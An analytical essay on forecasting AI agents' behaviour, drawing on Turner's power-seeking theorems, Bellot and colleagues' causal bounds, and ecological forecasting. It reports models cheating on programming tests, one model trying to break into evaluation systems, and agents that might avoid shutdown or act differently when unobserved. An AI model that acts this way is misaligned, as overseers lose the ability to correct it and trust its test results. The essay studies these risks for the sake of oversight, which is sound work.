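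Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. To do so, he has to know that his friend wants to get him there, plans well enough to do it, and knows the roads.

Readers of the essay objected that none of this is special to intelligence. One pointed out that if a thermostat is set to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature indefinitely without being able to predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The objection seems right to me, and it makes the idea more useful. We can predict outcomes for any system that keeps correcting its course towards a known target, until a disturbance is too large for it to correct, such as a front door left open in winter. Another reader suggested a pinball,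 which nearly always ends up in the hole at the bottom. That comparison is weaker because we can calculate where the ball will end up from the odds at each bumper, and RandomBlue shows that the same method fails for chess.

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The match was a public test of outcome prediction. After the second game, Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that the professionals who thought AlphaGo was making mistakes were themselves mistaken. They expected a strong player to build up visible territory, but AlphaGo was designed to maximise its chance of winning, even if it won by only half a point. An observer who thinks X is the best move and sees AlphaGo play Y should conclude that they misjudged X or Y.

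Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game. Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss at least partly invalidated his post, and guessed that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs". He also thought that the range of skill in which a machine usually beats people, but still has flaws they can exploit, might be wider than he had assumed. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, so the prediction about the winner was correct, but the loss disproved the stronger rule that its apparent mistakes are never real ones. He still applies that rule to chess programs, which left that range years ago. When an agent is still in the range, a weaker observer often can't tell whether an odd-looking act is brilliant or a blunder.

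Some predictions about an agent don't depend on how skilled it is. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but does know that it won't reach out and knock the board over. The program has no arm, and this structural limit guarantees the prediction for a chess program of any strength, unless it controls a robot.

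### Knowing what the agent is after

Deep Blue's programmers knew what it was trying to do because they had written down what counts as a win. Nobody writes down the goal of a trained network in this way, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum build a pessimistic argument on the difference. They define the prediction problem as the problem of telling whether running an AI system will lead to outcomes in some chosen set, such as those in which humanity survives. They think it is more fundamental than alignment, because to know that a system is aligned is already to know something about what it will do. And they suspect that growing intelligence makes it insoluble. (They released the essay on April Fools' Day, which Kuhn later called inadvisable.)

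They agree that nobody needs to predict AlphaGo's every move, but they object that "it will do whatever helps it win" assumes we know the goal. If having a goal just means tending to bring something about, as rabbits want carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them, then anyone who knows the goal has already made the prediction. If a goal is instead something the system picked up in training, observers may not know what it is. A robot that learned to find the red square in a maze may have learned to solve mazes or to like red ground, and in the second case it will start painting the floor once it gets red paint. They grant that a goal wired in directly by engineers would solve the problem, but they regard that as a fantasy for the kinds of system most likely to become very capable.

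*Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn's shorter version of the argument, applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. It claims that this method makes models no more predictable, because nobody knows in advance whether the trained behaviour will carry over to new situations. This claim is too strong, since a model fresh from pre-training may respond to a question with five more questions, but after this training it will quite reliably give an answer. The charge of circularity in the first horn of the argument is also too hasty. Someone who has watched rabbits eat carrots can predict by ordinary induction what the next rabbit will do with the next carrot, with the usual risk that the new case differs from the old ones.

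The point about learned goals is much stronger. Observers need to know an agent's goal to predict the outcome, and if they have the goal wrong, greater competence makes their predictions worse. For example, a clumsy robot that has learned to want red ground spoils a few tiles, but a very capable one will find more paint and spoil many more.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that no algorithm could certify a highly intelligent system as safe. Their premise is that no intelligent system can predict with certainty how its own deliberation will turn out, because it can't reach the result without weighing the reasons. They add that a safety algorithm would have to be simpler than the system it judges. But a sufficiently intelligent system could run any such algorithm on itself and would then know the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the premise.

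I don't think this argument works, because a safety check doesn't have to predict the whole result of a deliberation. A chess program that considers only legal moves will choose a legal move, and anyone who has read the code knows this before the search begins. The program could know it too, if it could reason about its code, and would still have to deliberate to find the move. The argument also requires the system to have access to the algorithm and to its own inner workings. The paper rejects withholding this access as ad hoc, since nobody knows how to build a generally intelligent agent that can't learn such things. But for a model that runs on a company's servers, keeping it from accessing the file of its own weights is an ordinary security problem, though perhaps a hard one.

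They concede that the argument doesn't apply to probabilistic predictions, which is a large concession. Without thinking it through, people can predict with high confidence that they won't have ice cream for dinner. To close this gap, they cite the good regulator theorem of 1970, which they read as requiring any controller to have the same structure as the thing it controls. On that reading, a controller for a dangerous AI would be just as dangerous. A thermostat is a counterexample to that reading, because it holds a room at 20°C without containing anything that resembles the weather.

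So greater intelligence can make an agent's actions harder to predict but their outcome easier to predict, as it does in chess. Predicting the outcome depends on knowing the agent's goal, however. Without that knowledge, we can look for predictions that hold for almost any goal, or ask how much the agent's past behaviour reveals.

### Predictions for almost any goal

If we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. *Vingean uncertainty* uses this example to introduce instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. An agent that has to cure a disease and one that has to win a chess tournament will both fail if someone switches them off first, and both could use more computers. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom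 and Stuart Russell have all argued on these grounds that highly intelligent agents will tend to seek power. This argument predicts a pattern of behaviour, but not the agent's final goal or its particular actions.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the idea using a Markov decision process, which has states, actions that lead from one state to another (possibly with some randomness), and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards weighted by a discount rate. A state's power is roughly how well an optimal agent can expect to do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have.

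*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the two main theorems. The first is that if the futures open to an agent in state A contain a copy of those open to it in state B, then the agent has at least as much power in A as in B for most reward functions, at any discount rate. "Copy" means that the futures match once we relabel the states. The second is that if two actions lead into separate regions that the agent can't reach in any other way, and the first region contains a copy of the second, then moving into the first tends to be optimal.

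For example, an agent might face a fork where going left gets it switched off and going right leads to a room with three doors, each opening onto a different final state. The agent cares only about which final state it ends up in. Counting being switched off, there are four final states and 24 ways to rank them. Being switched off comes first in only six of those rankings, so the agent should go right in the other 18. With 99 doors, it should go right under 99% of rankings. The agent should go right under most rankings because most of the final states lie that way, even if it has no survival instinct. Turner and colleagues show that many environments in which someone can shut an agent down have this kind of symmetry.

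These theorems count possible goals, but training doesn't choose among them at random. "Most" means that if we shuffle the same rewards among the states in every possible way, at least half of the results favour the larger region. Developers try to produce one of the unusual goals, such as a ranking in which the agent prefers to be switched off when somebody requests it. The theorems don't give the probability that developers will fail. They do show that developers have to aim for such a goal, because an arbitrary goal probably won't be one of these.

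Another objection is that an agent can be much better than people at a task and still be far from optimal, as AlphaGo was when it lost its fourth game against Lee. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), calls optimal policies a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents", but then extends the theory to learned policies. The mathematical notion of power is also very broad. It covers both a programmer who saves a copy of a file before editing it and a dictator who abolishes elections, since both are keeping options open. A report that an agent "seeks power" in this sense is therefore not alarming by itself. The prediction is refutable and worth worrying about only if it specifies the resource and the situation in advance.

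The AI Security Institute's cheating tests offer indirect evidence. One model tried to break into the institute's evaluation systems, which fits the pattern because access to them would have helped with almost any task in the test. The lack of a clear trend with capability fits less well, since one would expect agents closer to optimal to seek such access more often. Zhong and colleagues did find such a trend on software repairs. A simpler explanation for the cheating in both sets of tests is that training had rewarded these models for passing tests. A better experiment would offer agents with many different goals a resource their task doesn't require, or warn them of a coming shutdown, and see whether they behave alike.

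### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict its choice, because the choice also depends on what the agent believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much such an observer can infer about what the agent will do in a new environment from watching it in another.

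They describe both the world and the agent's picture of it with structural causal models. In such a model, a function determines each observed variable from some of the others and from hidden factors, and a probability distribution governs the hidden factors. No variable can cause itself, even indirectly. Once we have the functions, we can work out what happens if someone intervenes on a variable by replacing its function with a fixed value and leaving the rest alone. The result can differ from what we see without intervening. For example, people who carry umbrellas get rained on more than people who don't, but handing out umbrellas doesn't bring on rain.

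The agent has its own model of this kind and always takes the decision that is best under that model, as measured by Y, a score for success between 0 and 1. Bellot and colleagues claim only that a network behaves as if it had such a model, not that it contains one. They call the agent grounded in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for everything observable there, under every decision it could take. They assume the agent is competent in this sense, which is reasonable if it was trained thoroughly in that environment. The observers know the same probabilities from unlimited data in which the agent takes every possible decision at least some of the time.

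In the new environment, someone has fixed a variable Z at a value z. The agent is weakly predictable if there is at least one decision it would not take with any model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if observers can rule out all decisions but one. With only two options, weak and strong predictability are the same. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the decision that observers can rule out is the dangerous one.

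To rule out a decision d′, observers need some other decision d that looks better to the agent even when they compare the worst case for d with the best case for d′. Theorem 1 gives both cases. Let c be the context, meaning what the agent can see when it decides. P_d(z) is the share of training cases under decision d in which Z happened to equal z anyway, and P_d(c, z) is the share in which the context was also c. S_d is P_d(c, z) multiplied by the average success in those cases. Then:

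- worst case for d = S_d / (P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z))
- best case for d′ = (S_d′ + 1 − P_d′(z)) / (P_d′(c, z) + 1 − P_d′(z))

Observers can rule out d′ if and only if, for some d, the first quantity minus the second is greater than zero.

The important term is 1 − P_d(z), the share of cases in which Z had a value other than z. Where Z already equalled z, fixing it at z changes nothing, so the recorded outcome stands. In the remaining cases, nobody has seen what would happen if Z were fixed at z, and the agent might believe anything about it. The worst case for d counts them all as failures, so they add nothing to the numerator, while the best case for d′ counts them all as successes. Both extremes assume that all these cases would end up in context c, so both denominators include them.

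If there is no context to take into account, both denominators equal 1 and the condition depends on the sum of two shares. The first is the share of cases under d in which Z equalled z and the decision succeeded. The second is the share of cases under d′ in which Z equalled z and the decision failed. Observers can rule out d′ only if the sum is greater than 1.

### Two explanations of one clinic

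The paper's running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1 and affects whether a treatment works. The AI is grounded in the clinic where it trained. The task is to predict which treatment it will choose for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1.

Suppose patients come in five equally common types, which neither the clinic's records nor the AI can distinguish. The table shows what happens to each type at the clinic and what two possible internal models, A and B, imply for patients on the second drug. Each cell gives the result of treatment 0, followed by the result of treatment 1.

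| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | At the clinic | Fixed at 1, model A | Fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails, works | fails, works | fails, works |
| 2 | 0 | fails, works | fails, fails | works, fails |
| 3 | 0 | works, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
| 4 | 1 | works, works | works, works | works, works |
| 5 | 0 | fails, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
| Success rate | | 2/5, 3/5 | 1/5, 4/5 | 4/5, 2/5 |

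Both models fit everything observed at the clinic. They make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, and differ only on the other three types, whom nobody has seen with a blood pressure of 1. At the clinic the AI prefers treatment 1, which works for three patients in five, while treatment 0 works for two in five. On the second drug, an AI with model A will still choose treatment 1, but an AI with model B will switch to treatment 0.

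The bounds follow from the same table. Treatment 1 worked for both types whose blood pressure was already 1, and they make up 0.4 of the patients. How well it would work for the other 0.6 with blood pressure fixed at 1 is unknown, so the AI may believe that its success rate is anything from 0.4 to 1. Treatment 0 worked for only one of those two types, so its rate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The lead of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the lead of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The records favour treatment 1, whose lead is between −0.4 and 0.8, but observers can't rule out either treatment because neither minimum is above zero. Model B is the worst case for treatment 1, since it rates treatment 1 at 0.4 and treatment 0 at 0.8.

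No results from this clinic could have settled it. The treatments don't affect blood pressure, so each of the two shares in the simplified condition can be at most 0.4. Their sum therefore can't exceed 0.8, but the condition requires it to exceed 1. When the decision has no effect on Z and there is no context to consider, observers can rule something out only if Z had the new value in more than half of the training cases. This requirement is hard to meet when using ordinary records to learn how an agent will act in a rare situation.

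Experiments can get round it. Bellot and colleagues prove a second theorem for agents that are grounded in several environments, including ones where experimenters have fixed some of the variables, and the bounds become tighter. Someone who wants to know how a coding agent behaves when nobody reads its logs should therefore switch off the log-reading in some of the tests, and not wait for it to happen by chance. (This assumes the agent can't tell that it is in a test.)

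### Vague changes and looser assumptions

The AI in this example knows what has changed, but often an agent will know only that something has. For example, it may know that a hospital in another town has different patients, but not how they differ. By the third theorem, if an agent knows that the causes of some variable have changed but not in what way, observers can't rule out any decision in any context. The minimum lead of each decision over every other is −1, just as if the observers had no data. This may be the most discouraging result in the paper, because many cases of distribution shift are like this. It is a worst case, though, since it allows the agent to believe anything about the change.

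A little information can improve these bounds. If the AI learns that 90% of patients in an older population have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% at the clinic, the lower bound on treatment 1's lead rises from −1 to about −0.55, while the bound for treatment 0 stays at −1. The bounds aren't tight, so the AI may be more predictable than they suggest.

Bellot and colleagues also loosen their main assumptions one at a time. If the AI's probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.1, the original bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. They estimated these figures by random sampling, which tends to stop short of the true minimum, and calculating them directly gives −0.6 and −0.9. If the AI notices only differences in success above some threshold, the worst case for one decision must beat the best case for the other by more than that threshold.

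They also consider an agent that has learned a goal slightly different from the intended one, the case that worries Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health, under which at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the official measure also count as healthy. The bounds become −0.64 and −0.82. Without this assumption they return to −1, and observers can learn nothing about the choice from the agent's behaviour. Observers can therefore tolerate some uncertainty about the goal, but they need a reason to believe the 90% figure, which the theorem doesn't provide.

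Other assumptions make the AI easier to predict. Suppose it believes that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. It will then expect patients whose blood pressure is fixed at 1 to do as well as patients whose blood pressure was 1 without intervention. In that second group, treatment 1 worked for everyone who received it and treatment 0 worked for half, so the AI must choose treatment 1. The paper proves that a weaker assumption, that no hidden factor remains after accounting for a third measured variable, also tightens the bounds.

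Observers can't infer some of an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, however much data they have. On one definition, an agent regards a decision as fair if it thinks the result would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. At best, observers can place the difference in results that the agent expects within a range of width 1, which always includes zero. They can therefore never show from behaviour alone that the agent meant to be unfair, or that it came close to being fair. The paper also gives bounds on how much harm the agent believes it does compared with some default decision, but the printed formula can't be right, because it gives a harm of 1 when both decisions always succeed, while the paper's own definition gives 0.

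### What competence buys and what it costs

All these results depend on the agent being competent. If its beliefs about the clinic had nothing to do with what happens there, its behaviour there would place no limit on what it might do elsewhere. If its beliefs are grounded in what happens there, observers can use their own records as a partial record of those beliefs. Such grounding is more plausible for a capable agent than for a poor one, so ability can make an agent easier to predict here, as it can in chess.

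However, the theorems don't cover agents that simply make mistakes. A model whose errors vary from one attempt to the next, as language models' errors often do, may not behave as if it had any single picture of the world. The framework also leaves out feedback, which is a serious omission for a coding agent that edits a program, reads the error messages and edits it again. Nor does it cover an agent that has learned never to do certain things, whatever the expected benefit. It also makes no use of a model's own reports of what it would do. The observers could ask the medical AI which treatment it would choose, but Bellot and colleagues point out that its answer may not match what it does.

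More skill of the same kind wouldn't help either. The medical AI already knows everything it can learn from the clinic's records, and the bounds are still −0.4 and −0.8. An observer far more intelligent than the AI would get the same bounds from those records alone. Competence in more places would help. If the AI had also trained in a hospital where doctors sometimes fixed patients' blood pressure at 1, it would know how often each treatment works for those patients, and anyone with that hospital's records could predict its choice.

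## What has ecology learned about forecasting complex systems?

Ecologists have much the same problem as the observers of the medical AI. They have records of how a lake or forest behaved under past conditions, and people want to know what it will do under new ones. Over several decades, ecologists have learned a good deal about which forecasts succeed and why others fail, and some of this applies to AI.

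### Chaos in one line of algebra

The logistic map is a very simple model of a population, which the biologist Robert May made famous in 1976. Let x be the population as a fraction of the largest that could exist in its habitat. Then:

next year's x = r × x × (1 − x)

The number r sets how fast a small population grows, and the factor (1 − x) represents starvation as the habitat fills up. If r is 2.5, the population settles at 0.6. If r is 3.3, it eventually alternates between about 0.48 and 0.82. For most values of r between about 3.57 and 4, the population is chaotic: it never settles into a steady value or a repeating cycle, and two populations that start almost equal soon follow unrelated paths.

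At r = 4, a population of 0.1 goes to 0.36, then 0.92, 0.29 and 0.82. Chance plays no part, so anyone who knows the starting value exactly can calculate the rest. But an error in the starting value doubles on average at every step, so an error of one millionth grows to about a tenth in 17 steps, because 2^17 is about 131,000. Measuring the starting population a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten steps, because 2^10 is about a thousand.

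*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, points out that more intelligence doesn't remove the limits chaos puts on prediction. No forecaster, however intelligent, can predict the weather in detail more than about ten days ahead, because the measurements don't contain the necessary information. So chaos limits what an AI can predict about us as well as what we can predict about it.

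The long-run statistics of a chaotic process can still be easy to predict. At r = 4, almost any starting population will spend about 20% of its years below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9, and only 13% between 0.4 and 0.6. A forecaster with an ordinary measurement of the starting population cannot usefully predict its size in year 100, but can give these odds even for year one million. Such odds are a quantitative form of what Hayek called pattern prediction.

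Chaos is also different from computational irreducibility. A chaotic process is hard to predict because we lack information about where it started, whereas an irreducible one would be hard to predict even if we knew that perfectly. At r = 4, we can calculate the population in any year without working through the years in between, because if the starting value is sin²(θ), the value after n steps is sin²(2^n × θ). But each step doubles the angle, so predicting the population in year 100 requires knowing θ to about 100 binary digits.

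### Poor models or unpredictable systems?

*The limits to prediction in ecological systems* (Beckage, Gross and Kauffman, 2011) argues that ecological forecasts often fail because the system itself is hard to predict, although ecologists usually blame the model and try to improve it. The paper separates realised predictability, which is how well people can forecast a system with the models they have, from intrinsic predictability, which is how well they could forecast it with the best possible model. More data and better equations can raise realised predictability as far as the intrinsic limit, but they can't raise the limit itself.

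They give three reasons for thinking that the limit is low for ecosystems. The first is that nobody can list in advance which features of the environment will matter to a species in conditions it has never met. The second is the number of interactions. Ten species form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and the strength of an interaction, or even whether it helps or harms, can change when another species arrives. The third is that living things create new ways of living, as trees did for climbing animals and for plants that grow on branches. They compare this to an economy, in which nobody a century ago could have valued an internet search company.

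They conclude from this that many ecosystems are computationally irreducible, so that the only way to find out whether an introduced species will take over is to watch it. The three reasons don't establish that. Irreducibility would hinder prediction even for someone who knew all the rules, whereas the first and third reasons are mostly that we don't know them. A later review, *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015), notes that little is known about how irreducible real ecological communities are. The three reasons are still good grounds for expecting poor forecasts.

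Beckage and colleagues accept that coarser forecasts can work, and they give a forest as an example. When an old tree falls, it leaves a gap in the canopy, and which seedling fills it depends on the nearby seeds, their growth rates and how they compete. Nobody can predict which species will fill a particular gap. But the results average out over many gaps, so ecologists can forecast the overall mix of species approximately, much as physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

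They warn, however, that most ecosystems may be "small-to-middle-number systems", with too many parts to follow individually but too few, or too locally connected, for their effects to average out. Trees compete only with their neighbours, unlike gas molecules, which mix thoroughly. If the seedlings of one species do best near their parents, an early accident could determine what grows on a whole hillside.

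They also conjecture that added complexity makes a system harder to forecast only up to some threshold, perhaps quite a low one. If that is right, a very large network needn't be harder to forecast than a moderately large one. The conjecture comes from Wolfram's work on cellular automata, not from measurements of ecosystems.

### How far a forecast reaches

To replace general optimism or pessimism with a number, Petchey and colleagues propose the forecast horizon. A forecaster chooses a measure of accuracy and a threshold below which a forecast is no longer useful. The horizon is the distance at which average accuracy falls below the threshold. For a chaotic process it is roughly

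horizon ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

where δ is the error at the start, Δ is the largest error the user can tolerate, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. For the logistic map at r = 4, λ is ln 2, which gives the 17 steps above. If λ is negative, errors shrink and the horizon is infinite.

Elisa Benincà and colleagues kept plankton from the Baltic Sea in a laboratory tank for about eight years. They sampled the nutrients and ten groups of organisms 690 times and used a neural network to forecast the changes. Its short-term forecasts accounted for 70–90% of the variation, but chaotic dynamics limited useful forecasts to between 15 and 30 days, even though the researchers kept most conditions constant.

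A forecast horizon can also be measured in space. If someone uses bird counts from one place in North America to predict which birds live elsewhere, and requires a correlation of at least 0.7, the horizon is about 600 km. Whoever will use the forecast should choose the threshold. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, give the example of farmers who need weather forecasts to be 80% accurate. If the horizon for that accuracy is ten days, a monthly forecast is no use to them.

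Horizons also depend on what is being forecast. Petchey and colleagues simulated a community of competing species and found that, when the species could evolve, forecasts of the community's total mass stayed useful for longer than forecasts of one species' numbers. This is probably because when one species declines, its competitors take its place. Without evolution, the two horizons were about the same, so a total isn't always easier to forecast than its parts.

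Predictions don't always become less accurate as new cases become less like the known ones. In another of their cases, a model predicted which newly introduced plants the moths and butterflies of Central Europe would eat. It did better on plants only distantly related to an insect's usual food than on close relatives. Many of these insects eat plants from roughly one family, so it is easy to rule out a plant from another family but hard to say which plants within the family they will accept. People who test AI systems therefore shouldn't assume that the cases least like their tests are always the hardest to predict.

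Predictions about the direction of a change can also fail. In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis studied how models of food webs respond to a lasting change, such as the addition of fish. He counted the direction of an effect as settled if it was the same in at least 95% of cases, given the uncertainty about how strongly the species affect one another. Often the direction was not settled. For example, adding fish that eat algae-eating animals should increase the algae, but the fish may also eat predators of those animals, which would reduce the algae. Later work found that some directions are settled, though fewer as a food web gains species and links.

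### Where the error comes from

Two forecasts can be equally bad for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Dietze, in *Prediction in ecology* (2017), divides the uncertainty of a forecast into parts. If we ignore correlations between the parts and treat small changes as having proportional effects, then

variance of the next value ≈ a² × Var(current state) + b² × Var(drivers) + c² × [Var(parameters) + Var(differences between cases)] + Var(process error)

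The drivers are outside influences such as the weather. The parameters are the model's fixed numbers, such as a growth rate, and the differences between cases arise because these numbers may vary between sites or years. Process error comes from whatever the model omits or gets wrong, including chance events and errors in its equations. The numbers a, b and c measure how much the forecast changes when the state, a driver or a parameter changes slightly. A badly measured quantity therefore adds little error to the forecast if the system isn't sensitive to it.

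Only the first term feeds back on itself. If a is greater than 1, errors about the current state grow exponentially and soon outweigh the other terms. The weather is like this, which is why meteorologists spend so much on measuring the atmosphere every day. If a is less than 1, those errors shrink over time. Dietze suspects that most ecological forecasts are like this, because chaotic populations would often crash and risk extinction.

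For example, Dietze forecast the carbon dioxide passing in and out of an old forest in Michigan every half hour for 16 days. In this model a was about 0.8, so errors about the starting state almost vanished within five hours. Process error made up 73–81% of the uncertainty in a typical half-hourly forecast, depending on the method of calculation. But it made up only 4% of the uncertainty in the forecast of the 16-day total, where errors in the parameters accounted for 57% and errors in the weather forecast for 39%.

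This is because random errors partly cancel, whereas a wrong parameter shifts every forecast in the same direction. There are 768 half hours in 16 days. If each had an independent random error of typical size 1, the total would typically be wrong by about 28, the square root of 768. A constant error of 0.1 in each half hour would make the total wrong by about 77. The same applies to estimating how often an agent cheats. More runs reduce the random error, but not the error that comes from using test tasks that are all slightly easier than the real ones.

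How well a forecast works also depends on where the variation lies. Dietze imagines two studies of ten sites over ten years, with the same total variation. In the first, three-quarters of the variation is between sites, so a forecaster can predict a familiar site next year fairly well but not a new site. In the second, three-quarters is between years, so a new site this year is easier to predict than a familiar one next year. GPT-5's cheating rates, which differed so much between two sets of programming tasks, look more like the first case, with tasks in place of sites.

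### Simple forecasts and demanding tests

Petchey and colleagues call for public forecasting competitions in which everyone predicts the same data, as already happens in economics and machine learning. The comparisons they review are unfavourable to ecological theory. For some wild animal populations, the most accurate forecast was that the next count would equal the last one. Statistical models of where species live have also been more accurate than models that include more biology.

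Many ecologists still prefer models of the underlying processes, because these ought to work better in conditions nobody has observed. Beckage and colleagues make this case for vegetation models based on plant physiology, since future climates will probably be unlike today's. The expectation is reasonable, but it holds only if the model includes the right processes. A mechanistic guarantee for a neural network has the same requirement, and predictions based on a partial understanding of the network's computation may be worse than predictions based on a record of its past behaviour.

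Xu and colleagues review attempts to estimate the highest accuracy that any method could reach. If the best existing method falls far short of that limit, more work on it is likely to improve predictions. If it is already close, more work can achieve little, even if its accuracy is poor. Ecologists disagree about which situation they are in. According to *The Future of Predictive Ecology* (Elliott-Graves, 2020), many think their predictions aren't accurate often enough, but they don't agree on how to improve them.

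Pattern-oriented modelling is one way to choose between models when exact forecasts aren't possible. Modellers require a model to reproduce several patterns at once, at different scales, rather than fit one measurement closely. A model of a fox population, for example, might have to match the average number of foxes, the spread of their ages and the spacing of their territories. Each pattern alone is weak evidence, since many wrong models will fit it. But if one wrong model in five fits any given pattern by luck, and the matches are independent, only one in 125 will fit all three. Modellers then have to test the remaining model on something they didn't use to build it.

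This method would suit explanations of how AI agents behave. For example, in tests by Zhong and colleagues, stricter instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short programming problems but made much less difference on software repairs. The idea that agents cheat on programming tests only because they misunderstand their instructions fits the first result but not the second.

### Whelks that eat lobsters

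In the 1980s, scientists studied two islands off South Africa, four kilometres apart. Lobsters covered the seabed around one, while the other had mussels and whelks (a kind of sea snail) but no lobsters. Local fishermen remembered lobsters at both islands until the early 1970s. Lobsters normally eat whelks, but when the scientists put about 1,000 lobsters back at the second island, the whelks ate them all within 45 minutes.

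The philosopher Alkistis Elliott-Graves, in *Ecological Complexity* (2023), uses this case to argue that ecosystems are hard to forecast mainly because of causal heterogeneity, meaning that the causes at work vary across places and times. Size matters less. A gas has vastly more parts than a seabed, but it is easier to predict because its molecules behave alike everywhere. A forecaster who had learned from the first island that lobsters eat whelks would have been badly wrong about the island four kilometres away.

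Such surprises are common. In a survey that Elliott-Graves cites, 98% of established field ecologists had met with something similar, and many said that most surprising results never went to a journal. The published record may therefore make ecosystems look more regular than they are. (Developers have a similar choice about which strange incidents with their own models to publish.)

Some ecologists take the surprises as a sign that their science is immature and needs general laws. Elliott-Graves is more optimistic. She thinks that ecological research is sound in principle but has a difficult subject, and that ecologists can predict and intervene successfully without general laws. She draws on the biologist Richard Levins, who argued in 1966 that modellers want their models to apply to many systems, represent causes realistically and predict precisely, but that beyond some point improving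 two of these means giving up some of the third. An ecologist who accepts a narrow scope can therefore keep realism and precision. In earlier work, Elliott-Graves (2018) defended moderate generalisations, which cover a particular phenomenon or type of system, against critics who consider them unscientific.

On this view, the finding that stricter instructions reduce cheating by GPT-5 on short programming problems is legitimate knowledge, even if nothing similar holds for all models and tasks. The difficulty is knowing whether it applies in a new setting before acting on it there.

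### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Dietze's division of uncertainty shows where an AI agent resembles an ecosystem and where it doesn't.

| Source of error | Ecosystem | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Ecologists estimate it from samples | Engineers can record it exactly |
| Drivers | Weather, pollution, new species | Users' requests, files, websites |
| Parameters | Ecologists estimate them from limited data | Engineers have every weight, but testers must estimate quantities such as a cheating rate |
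| Differences between cases | Sites, years, species | Tasks, instructions, versions of the model |
| Process error | Chance births and deaths, wrong equations | Random draws of tokens, wrong simplified models |

The biggest difference between an AI agent and an ecosystem is that people can copy the agent. Nobody can copy or rewind the Baltic Sea, but a developer can save an agent's complete state, start a thousand runs from it, and change one instruction in half of them. An exact replay starts with no error, so even a chaotic process would have an unlimited forecast horizon. AI Impacts argues that this wouldn't work for a brain, because where its activity is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second.

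Copying also makes irreducibility much less of a problem. Beckage and colleagues object that without a shortcut, we have to wait for the forest to grow. But a company doesn't need a shortcut to predict what its coding agent will do, because it can run a copy of the agent on a copy of its files overnight and check the results before letting the agent touch the originals.

This works only for what is inside the copy. A live website or a colleague's reply is outside it, and a small difference in either can soon change what the agent does. Testers could measure how quickly this happens by starting pairs of identical runs, changing one small detail in one run of each pair, and counting the steps until the agent acts differently in the two runs. That would give a forecast horizon for the agent's specific actions on that kind of task.

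Averages are more reliable when thousands of unconnected people use the system, much like the molecules of a gas, than when a dozen agents all edit the same program. Those agents are more like neighbouring trees, because one agent's mistake becomes the next one's starting point. Testers who measured each agent separately could miss this effect.

Ecosystems and AI agents both face new conditions that they partly create. Xu and colleagues describe this as a general feature of complex systems, whose parts adapt to their surroundings, change them, and then have to adapt again. A coding agent, for example, will later have to repair programs it wrote, and people who come to trust it may give it harder tasks and check its work less. The third reason that Beckage and colleagues give also applies to AI with little change, because nobody can test an agent on kinds of work that don't exist yet. A company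 can at least limit its agent to familiar work, whereas nobody can keep a forest in familiar conditions.

The comparison between ecology and AI is weakest where developers redesign a system and train it against their tests. Plankton don't adapt to an ecologist's survey, but when a model fails a test, its developers may train it until it passes. The test is then no longer an independent sample of the model's behaviour. If the test was for cheating, for example, developers can't tell from the improved score whether the model has stopped cheating in general or only on tasks like those in the test. Petchey and colleagues insist that forecasters test their models on data they didn't use to build them. For forecasts about AI, developers must also keep the test data out of the training of the AI system itself.

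Markets are a closer parallel. AI Impacts points out that traders act on the patterns they find in prices, so a pattern may disappear once people have found it. Ecology has a milder version of this problem, since a forecast can prompt someone to intervene, and the intervention then makes the forecast false.

A new version of a model may also differ from the old one in ways that nobody outside the company knows about, so records from the old version may not apply. It is still worth making the crude forecast that did so well for wild animals, which here means predicting that each new version will misbehave as often as the last. If a more sophisticated method can't beat that forecast, there is no reason to rely on the method.

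## Can tests forecast how often a model will misbehave after release?

A developer can forecast that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one just by keeping records of the last one's behaviour. A more accurate forecast requires testing the new model before release, and even a perfect test result is weaker evidence of good behaviour after release than it seems.

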